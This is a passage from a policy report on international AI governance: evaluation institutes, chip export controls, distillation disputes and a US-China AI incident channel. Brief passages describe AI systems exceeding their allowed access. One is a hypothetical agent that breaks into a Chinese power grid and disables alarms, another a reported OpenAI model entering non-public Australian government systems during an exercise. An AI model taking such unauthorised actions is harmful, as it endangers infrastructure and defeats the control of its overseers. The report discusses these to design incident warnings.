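The institute network works faster and less formally. In July 2026, 20 months after its launch, it finished its first guidance, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). The guidance builds on another NIST document, AI 800-2, and is for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments.

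The guidance addresses the disagreement over the reading test by advising testers who compare models to always score the answers in the same way. They may vary the instructions to find out the most a model can do, because a model may score below its ability on a prompt that doesn't suit it, but they should record every change and its effect. On this advice, the American team's 82.7 and the British team's 73.3 could both be valid, as long as each team said what it was trying to measure.

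The guidance covers only automated tests, mainly of what a model can do. It leaves out agents, deliberate attacks on safeguards, studies of whether a model makes people better at a task, and how to interpret results. These are probably what a government most needs to decide whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, asks companies to report on how they manage AI risks. Its leaders began the Hiroshima Process in May 2023 and published an 11-point code of conduct for AI developers that October. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run a reporting system for the code. Companies answer questions on topics such as how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers online. Twenty organisations had submitted reports by April 2025.

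The reports are voluntary, and neither the G7 nor the OECD audits the answers, so a government that wants to know how a model behaves still has to test it. The reports do let customers and journalists compare what a company wrote with what it later did, and companies can fill out one questionnaire for all seven countries instead of one for each.

### Warning an ally

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

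Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse said those questions were "for NSA".

The British confirmation was useful even without details, because the public could not check the NSA's warning and a second agency that knew more than the public was now vouching for it. Whitehouse also cleared up a likely confusion by saying that the new discovery was separate from the theoretical attack on next-generation encryption in research Anthropic had published on 30 November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office backed the NSA's assessment too, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

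The two countries agreed on the facts, but their advice differed. The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which should withstand quantum computers. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse stressed that the dates "aren't optional". The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) told organisations that cryptography was developing faster than usual and that they had to keep pace. A company with offices in both countries could reasonably be unsure how quickly to move.

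This warning went through an intelligence partnership decades older than the AI institutes. The institute network's stated purpose is measurement. Several of its members, such as Kenya and Singapore, are outside Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, and may have had to wait for the NSA's public notice. A policy that promises to warn "allies and partners" should therefore state which office sends the warning, who receives it, and what the recipient may repeat in public.

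### Staff, money and access to models

Governments often sign joint statements without giving anyone the time to carry them out. At the network's launch, participants announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). The money was for that one research subject rather than for a shared testing staff.

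The joint tests relied on members' own employees, which limited their scope. In the third test, the cybersecurity teams had time for only two variations each of the agents' instructions and tools. A drafter who wants more extensive testing should specify how many people the country will lend to joint tests and who will pay for translation and computing time.

Government testers also need access to companies' models. At Bletchley, companies had accepted government testing, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers still hadn't given the British institute access to their models before release. Access improved once institutes signed agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the American institute in August 2024, and the American and British institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

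By contrast, every named model in the network's joint tests was open-weight, so anyone could already download it. The testers said their aim was to work out methods, and open-weight models are fine for that. But testing them can't give Canada or Kenya early notice of what the next frontier model will be able to do. For that, an ally needs either its own agreement with the developer or a partner willing to pass on results.

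### The institutes in late 2026

The network is still active, with all ten founding members and Britain as coordinator. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 alongside a major machine learning conference. Their next task is further guidance, especially on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This guidance is already late, given how poorly agents did in the third test and how many companies have started using them since.

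Singapore's AI safety institute has written about how to test a whole AI product rather than just the model inside it. France's institute advises testers with little money to start with quick, light tests and go deeper only if those find something. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a test, run with South Korea alone, of whether agents leak sensitive data in customer service and office work. Two countries can organise such a test more easily than ten, and can then share the method with the others.

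The United States is still a member, but Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models leaves open whether allied institutes will receive American testers' findings.

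## Deciding who may buy AI chips and use the strongest models

Like the allied institutes, other foreign users can't count on access to the strongest models or the chips that developers train them on. The American government largely decides which foreigners may buy these chips by granting or refusing export licences. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and handles the applications.

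Whether an exporter gets a licence usually depends on how the Bureau reviews that type of application. The Bureau normally grants the licence under a presumption of approval and refuses it under a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review leaves officials free to decide either way. Licence exceptions let a company ship without applying if it meets certain conditions. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends these controls to chips from factories in Taiwan and elsewhere.

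The Bureau began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, saying they could be used for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. A year later it extended the controls to other countries of concern and to Chinese companies' operations anywhere in the world.

### The three groups in the AI Diffusion Rule

By early 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security had credible reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. A week before Biden left office, it responded with a worldwide licence requirement. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries by how likely officials thought people there were to divert or misuse the chips.

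| Group | Members | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt partners | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No licence, if the buyer certifies that it will follow certain conditions |
| Middle group | Every country not in the other two groups | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then denial |
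| Embargoed group | Macau and 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Presumption of denial |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the middle group at about 120 countries. That looks low, since about 150 of the UN's 193 members remain after subtracting the United States and the other two groups.

The embargoed group is an existing list of countries under American arms embargoes, so it has little to do with AI. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the list also includes Haiti, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. The Bureau therefore treated some of the world's poorest countries the same way as America's main competitor in AI.

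A company was in the same group as the country where it or its parent had its headquarters. The French office of a Chinese company, for example, counted as Chinese and couldn't use France's exemption.

### How many chips a country could buy

The Bureau capped each middle-group country at 790,000,000 units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027 combined. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

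- Score of one H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- Chips within the cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

Perkins Coie also arrives at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The cap, taken from the rule, and the score, taken from the chip's specifications, are both correct. However, a country buying newer chips would have got fewer. Nvidia's next-generation B200 scores about 36,000 on IFP's figures, so the same cap would have covered only about 22,000 of them.

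The cap of 50,000 H100s for each middle-group country applied only to ordinary licences, so a country could have more. A government could double the cap by giving the United States security assurances. Any single buyer outside the embargoed group could also import up to 26,900,000 units of processing performance a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s, which is plenty for a university.

The largest allowance was for data-centre companies that passed an American security review. By 2027, each company could have had up to 5,064,000,000 units in each country, or about 320,000 H100s, and none of this counted towards the national cap. One approved company could therefore have held six times the computing power allowed under a country's entire cap. The Bureau set these limits about a year behind the computing power it thought the most advanced models would need.

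So the cap mostly pressured data-centre companies to accept American security conditions. Companies from the United States and the exempt countries could apply for a broader approval to build data centres in many countries. But they had to keep at least 75% of their computing power in the United States and the exempt countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of their computing power in the United States.

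### Allies in the middle group

Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle group. They included Poland, Portugal and Greece, which are all NATO allies, so belonging to a military alliance wasn't enough to be exempt. The Bureau chose its exempt partners by whether their governments had measures against diversion and whether companies there would use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests.

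The European Union is a single market, so a Polish company and a German one could compete for the same customers while facing different rules for buying the same chip. India and Israel, both close security partners of the United States, were also in the middle group.

America's partners and allies protested the rule, as did the industry, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It also promised a replacement, according to the firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

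The Bureau then left the rule in place for another 18 months without enforcing it. Exporters could not be sure which parts still applied, because some of the rule repeated older requirements. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded them that they still needed licences to supply Chinese companies anywhere in the world, since that requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule. A government can calm allies quickly by announcing that it will not enforce a rule, but it should publish a list of the requirements still in force on the day it makes the announcement.

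Meanwhile the administration dealt with some countries one at a time. During Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, the United States agreed an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates, which had been in the middle group. A bilateral deal can fit one country's needs and security problems better than a uniform cap. But it favours governments with money and access to the president, and other countries can't tell how to get the same terms.

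### Selling older chips to China

In November 2025, the administration decided not to let China buy a version of Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest line of chips. Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved license applications for the previous generation, including Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 on processing performance. The H200 qualifies at 15,832, the same score as the H100, while the B200, a Blackwell chip, is well over the limit.

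The exporter must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers or reduce the factory capacity available to them. Total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment to confirm what the chips can do.

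The laboratory can check a chip's speed but not what a customer later does with it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, argues in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips or for what, so some of the benefit will reach the Chinese military.

IAPS estimates that the 50% limit would allow about 890,000 chips, nearly 18 times what the Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap would have allowed Poland, a NATO ally, over three years. The Bureau can still refuse any application. The estimate assumes American sales of almost two million eligible chips in a year, but IFP thinks Nvidia made only about 160,000 H100s and H200s in 2025, after about 2.5 million in 2024. The actual limit therefore depends heavily on which shipments officials count.

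Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. IFP later warned that these chips need the same scarce memory as newer ones. If memory makers can't expand their output, every 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for everyone else. The Bureau's conditions protect only customers in the United States, so Chinese orders could be filled before those from US allies.

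### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that aims to strengthen the supply chains behind AI. On 23 June 2026, the State Department announced that the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined, according to ABC Color's *UE, Alemania y Países Bajos se suman a iniciativa de EE.UU* (2026). Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia were already members.

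Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, counts 24 members of Pax Silica, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama, which were due to join the same week. Biden's rule had put all five in the middle group, along with India and Greece. The Trump administration therefore has a wider circle of partners than Biden did, but it offers them fewer firm commitments. The European Commission has confirmed that the Pax Silica declaration isn't legally binding, so a member can't rely on it to get chips.

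France was among the sharpest critics inside the Union and described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". Ding Chun, of Fudan University in Shanghai, warned that European countries might have to buy more American technology and accept American restrictions on their own trade. Tao's article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in encouraging European doubts, but the French objection was reported by Euronews.

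The Netherlands may be the most important new member because it exports chipmaking machines. China's chip shortage depends on the Dutch and other allied governments restricting sales of these machines, which gives those governments some bargaining power with Washington.

### The November 2026 rule

A Chinese company can train a model by renting time on chips in a data centre in another country, so that only data crosses the Chinese border. The Bureau tried to close this gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

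Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world, whether in London or Kuala Lumpur, if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies from the embargoed group. The threshold is 12,000,000 units, or about 760 H100s, counted across all the sites a company has linked together. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

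The Bureau also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considered these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can get chips more easily than its Malaysian competitor. Singapore, which has led much of the institute network's joint testing, is now also a suspected route for diverted chips.

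The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal. The scandal drew attention to Megaspeed, a Chinese company that reportedly had deals for $12 billion of Nvidia's chips, some of which may have gone to China. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that the resignation heightened concern about China renting chips in Southeast Asia.

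The announcement also came in the week of a planned visit by Trump to China, and amid divisions in the administration over chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although Commerce issued it. A foreign government planning a data centre might therefore be unsure which part of the American government will write the next rule.

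The Bureau skipped the usual consultation and is taking comments until 19 January 2027, after the rule has taken effect. It used the same document to formally remove most of the Diffusion Rule.

### Who may use the models

American controls on models are much looser than those on chips. The main attempt to tighten them was in the Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau would have refused licences by default for most destinations outside the partner group, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once. The rule didn't restrict foreigners who use a model over the internet, since they never hold the weights and the developer can keep its safeguards in place.

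The Bureau exempted open-weight models, as well as any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, since guarding a model does little good when anyone can download a better one. The rule would therefore have covered fewer American models whenever a foreign competitor, such as a Chinese company, released a stronger open-weight model. The Bureau never enforced the control on weights, and it abolished the category in November 2026.

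The voluntary early-access scheme in Trump's June 2026 order may let officials learn before release that a model is good at breaking into computer systems, but it gives them no power to stop the model's sale abroad. In practice, whether a hospital in Nairobi or a ministry in Warsaw can use a model depends mostly on where the developer decides to offer it. The restricted release of Claude Mythos showed that a developer and the government can also agree on limits informally. Such agreements are quick, but they give foreign users no published criteria and nobody to appeal to.

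### The dispute over copying

Distillation avoids controls on both chips and weights, because a developer needs only a model's answers to copy its abilities. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

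In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly already defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common, and it isn't illegal in itself. The United States objects to companies distilling a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid in their terms of use. Breaching those terms is mainly a matter between a company and its customer, so the American government would need some other legal basis to punish it.

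The two sides also disagree about how much copying matters. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. If the official is right, stricter chip controls will do less to preserve the American lead than their supporters hope, though distillation still requires many chips.

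### Do the controls work?

The best evidence for the controls is China's shortage of chips. In December 2025, IFP estimated that China's output of AI chips would be 1–4% of American output in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, planned to have a chip matching the H200 no earlier than the end of 2027. Its chips were also less reliable, and DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on them after the Chinese government made it work with Huawei. IFP supports strict controls, and its figures are forecasts that assume the United States and its allies keep restricting exports of chipmaking machines.

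Smuggling is harder to measure because the people who know the numbers have good reason to hide them. In 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor or major source of supply. American prosecutors have brought criminal cases over alleged attempts to smuggle H100s and H200s. Smuggling estimates exclude chips rented from foreign data centres, because renting them was often not clearly illegal.

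The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in chips. IFP estimated that, without legal sales or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Yet by late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were only some months behind the strongest American ones. This is partly because developers were still using chips from earlier years, and most Chinese models were trained on American hardware. Copying also helps. A shortage of chips may also hurt China more in running models for millions of users than in training one good model, and a comparison of the best models wouldn't show that.

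The controls have therefore probably done more to limit how much AI China can run than how good its best models are. A government should decide which of these it wants to limit before it writes a rule.

### Strict controls, broad sales or none

Supporters of strict controls argue that China can't make enough chips to meet its own demand, so American sales add to its total instead of replacing Huawei's. IFP calculated that unlimited H200 sales would shrink the American advantage in new computing power to less than sevenfold, and to near parity in the most extreme case. That would help Chinese companies build better models, run more AI agents and rent computing power to other countries. But the controls have to keep expanding to stay effective. The Bureau started with chips going to China, and by November 2026 it was asking data centres worldwide who their customers' parent companies were.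 Each extension puts more of the burden on allies and developing countries. The small gap between American and Chinese models also raises some doubt about how much advantage the controls provide.

The argument for broad sales is the same one the White House made for its full-stack export packages. It is most convincing for friendly countries, where strict caps cause resentment and the risk of diversion is manageable, and much weaker for China. Chinese regulators banned imports of two weaker Nvidia chips, ostensibly to support domestic chips, so Beijing evidently intends to avoid the dependence the sales are supposed to create. China also has few chips to spare for export, which undercuts the claim that Huawei would quickly replace American suppliers elsewhere. IFP adds that very large sales could let Chinese cloud companies compete with American ones abroad.

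A government could also lift all the controls. They give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and if it succeeds, the United States will have lost both the sales and the leverage. They also keep useful technology from people who pose no threat, and they strain relations between two governments that need to discuss accidents. But China was already pursuing self-sufficiency, and IFP expects it to continue whatever Washington sells. The controls haven't prevented talks either, since the two countries agreed on a regular AI dialogue in September 2026 with most of the controls in place. A government also can't take back chips once a rival has bought them.

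The argument for lifting controls is much stronger for countries such as Haiti and South Sudan, which are on the embargoed list because of arms embargoes and are very unlikely to train a frontier model. A new rule could give buyers there the small-order exception that Biden's rule gave the middle group, with extra checks on military users, and leave the controls on China unchanged.

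## Talking to a rival about AI risks

The United States restricts China's access to chips, but the two governments also discuss AI accidents and misuse. They have agreed to set up an incident channel but haven't published the details needed to operate it.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). China sent officials from its foreign ministry, four other government bodies and a Communist Party foreign policy office.

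Both governments called the talks constructive, but the Americans objected to the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese objected to American pressure on their AI industry, including the chip controls, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, which the United States did not endorse. The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules.

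Part of the trouble was who attended. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. China's science and industry ministries also took part, but the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania was in charge. Governments can avoid this fairly easily by agreeing beforehand on the rank and expertise of their delegates.

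At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike. Neither government had announced any plan to let a computer launch missiles, so the promise required little of them. It also doesn't cover software that detects an attack or advises the person who decides, where a mistake could be just as deadly.

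Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of the Geneva process "modest". The governments planned a second round, but it never took place. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in reviving the talks and concentrated on chips.

### Beijing and New York, 2026

The talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed on a government dialogue. The White House had not formally announced it by then, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had largely confirmed it in interviews.

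Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor, but that he wanted some. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the strongest models away from non-state actors. Rivals can agree on this aim more easily than on most others, because a terrorist group with a strong model would threaten both of them.

Little happened in public for the next four months. In early September, Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the long gap since Geneva "remarkable" given the growing number of incidents involving frontier models. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, wanted practical cooperation alongside competition.

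On 20 September, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Greer said the talks did not cover chip controls, although China had consistently wanted to reopen that subject.

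Li told reporters that the talks were "not bad". The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the talks candid, in-depth and constructive, but it contained no response to the American proposal.

Security officials and diplomats had led the talks in Geneva, while economic and trade officials led those in New York. The trade officials meet often and have their leaders' attention, but they risk making AI safety one more item to trade against tariffs and farm purchases. They would also need technical staff to help them discuss how a model escaped from a test.

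### The September agreement in two versions

The White House published the results of Xi's state visit on 25 September, and China published its own list the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts AI seventh of the eight.

Apart from the choice between "AI" and "Super Intelligence", the two texts differ in small ways. The White House wrote that the countries "established" the dialogue, while China wrote that they "agree on the establishment" of one. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and China said "in November 2026", so only the American wording allowed for an earlier meeting.

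Berkowitz reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use its name for AI, "SI". The Chinese list doesn't use that name. The difference wouldn't matter much in a general statement, but in an incident channel an official might have to decide whether a fairly ordinary model that caused a serious accident counts as "SI".

Neither text defines an incident. The Chinese list includes a separate promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An AI accident that looks like an attack could therefore fall under either arrangement, and officials would need to know in advance which one to use.

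On 28 September, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking to Washington and repeated that the United Nations should be central to AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). China also has its own new international organization in Shanghai. Washington wants a two-country arrangement for managing risk, which Beijing wants to fit into a broader system.

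### What happened in November

On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the US-China AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, which she did not name, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*).

玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave a fuller preview in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What the November dialogue will discuss"). It cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said there had been too little time in September to settle specifics. The account expected the two sides to work on a common definition of "major risk", then on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. It also wanted more countries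 to have a voice.

Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He confirmed that the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, and warned against illusions about their differences. The Chinese government's public summary of the September agreement didn't list testing or human judgment as subjects.

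Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The same day, Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

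The next day, Bessent made the largest claim, that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the nuclear understanding reached in Lima. But in a single sentence Bessent applied it first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. The Chinese account of the meeting includes only Xi's general remark about human control and doesn't mention military decisions.

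As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a separate November session of the dialogue. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. Either way, the two governments published no text, definition or procedure from any November talks. The next obvious occasion for talks is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

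### What an incident channel needs

Some commentators have compared the new channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Both governments have to know when to use such a line, who will answer and what the caller may say, and settling those questions is harder than setting up the line.

| Element | What the governments must settle | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which incidents require a warning | The US proposed national security events; no agreed definition |
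| Named contact | Which office sends and receives warnings at any hour | Nothing |
| Time limit | How soon the warning is due, and when the clock starts | Bessent wants prompt warnings; no number of hours |
| Protected content | What the sender may withhold, and how the recipient may use the rest | Nothing |
| Follow-up | What the recipient does next, and how both sides confirm that the incident is over | Nothing |

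Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public materials didn't specify a threshold, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. The leaders' statements in Shenzhen didn't specify any of these either. The governments may have good reason to keep a duty officer's telephone number secret, but they could publish the threshold and the time limit without helping an attacker.

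A hypothetical case shows why each element matters. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a Friday in December. A configuration error has left the test connected to the internet, and the agent breaks into the control network of a power company in Sichuan. American engineers notice at 2 pm in Washington, after the agent has switched off several alarms. It is 3 am on Saturday in Beijing, and the Chinese engineers on duty can see only that an intruder is working from American servers.

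In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia had little reason to suspect an attack because it is an American ally, but a rival might have suspected one.

Suppose an American company's AI has broken into the power grid in Sichuan, but nobody has lost power yet. If the rule requires a warning only after damage, the US government can stay silent until the power fails. A better rule would require a warning after any unauthorised entry into the other country's power, water, hospital or military systems. An incident channel also depends on a domestic duty for companies to report such entries, because the government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received.

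A warning to Beijing about an AI risk must reach someone who is awake, willing to answer and able to act on it, for example by calling the power company. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, according to the Pentagon. Both governments would need a named contact office that is staffed at all hours and allowed to reply without waiting for a minister.

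With a four-hour time limit, the deadline for a warning depends on when the clock starts. If it starts when the engineers notice the problem, at 2 pm in Washington, the warning is due at 6 pm. If it starts only when the company informs the government three hours later, the warning is due at 9 pm, and Chinese officials may already have decided by then that they are under attack. The sender should first send a short message, admitting what it doesn't know, and follow with a fuller account.

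China needs the addresses of the servers, the time of entry, a list of the alarms and confirmation that the company has stopped the agent. It doesn't need the model's weights or the company's test questions. It is harder to decide whether to share the software flaw that let the agent in. The power company must know about the flaw to repair its network, but American power companies may use the same software. Washington could warn operators at home shortly before it sends the details to Beijing, but it should still assume that Chinese intelligence officers will read the message.

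Beijing acknowledges the warning and checks the addresses against the power company's records, holding off any retaliation in the meantime. It has to check because a government could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident. The two sides speak again the next day to confirm that the agent is gone, and a week later the United States sends a written explanation. Both governments keep the explanation so that they can base the next threshold on a real case.

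Without these steps, the channel could make matters worse. A vague message that an American model "may have affected" a Chinese network might sound like a threat. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

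### Which safety research rivals can share

An incident warning is useful after something has gone wrong. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is meant to prevent incidents, but it raises harder questions about secrets.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses areas of research by whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. These risks vary by area, so cooperation on AI safety as a whole cannot be called safe or unsafe.

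| Area | What it involves | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check whether a developer or government is keeping an agreement | May be suitable |
| Protocols | Shared procedures for doing safety work | May be suitable |
| Infrastructure | Shared technical systems that support safety | More caution |
| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do and how they fail | More caution |

The last two areas call for more care. Each side would have to trust shared software that the other had helped to write and that could contain a backdoor. Test questions can be dangerous in themselves, and the results show a rival what the model can do.

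Bucknall and colleagues judged research on verification favourably, but carrying out verification is a different matter. Two teams can publish a method for proving how many chips a data centre used without revealing much, while an inspector inside a real data centre might see much more. For Bessent's agenda, the two governments could follow the Canadian institute's proposal to share methods but not dangerous questions. They could also keep the scores private.

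A subject for talks must matter to both governments as well as being low-risk. To find such subjects, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 40 American and Chinese government and company documents in *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They read the documents in the original languages, sorted their contents with an adapted version of the AGORA database's categories, and compared the risks they described and the ways of governing AI they favoured.

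Researchers found strong or moderate overlap between the two countries' documents in several areas. Documents from both countries expressed concern about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of systems, and supported involving many kinds of organisations in governance and using AI itself to improve safety.

These subjects are helpful for opening talks, but China and the United States can use the same words for different aims. In China, transparency often means that a company files details of its algorithm with a regulator, while an American document may use the word to mean an explanation for users. The comparison also came out before the White House released its Action Plan in July 2025, so it doesn't cover how far American priorities have moved since. Reliability is probably the best subject to start with, because neither government wants a model to fail in a power station.

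### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

American testers also need to know whom to talk to in China, which has no single government laboratory like Britain's AI Security Institute. China's declared counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared publicly around the Paris summit in February 2025. This coalition of existing institutions includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry.

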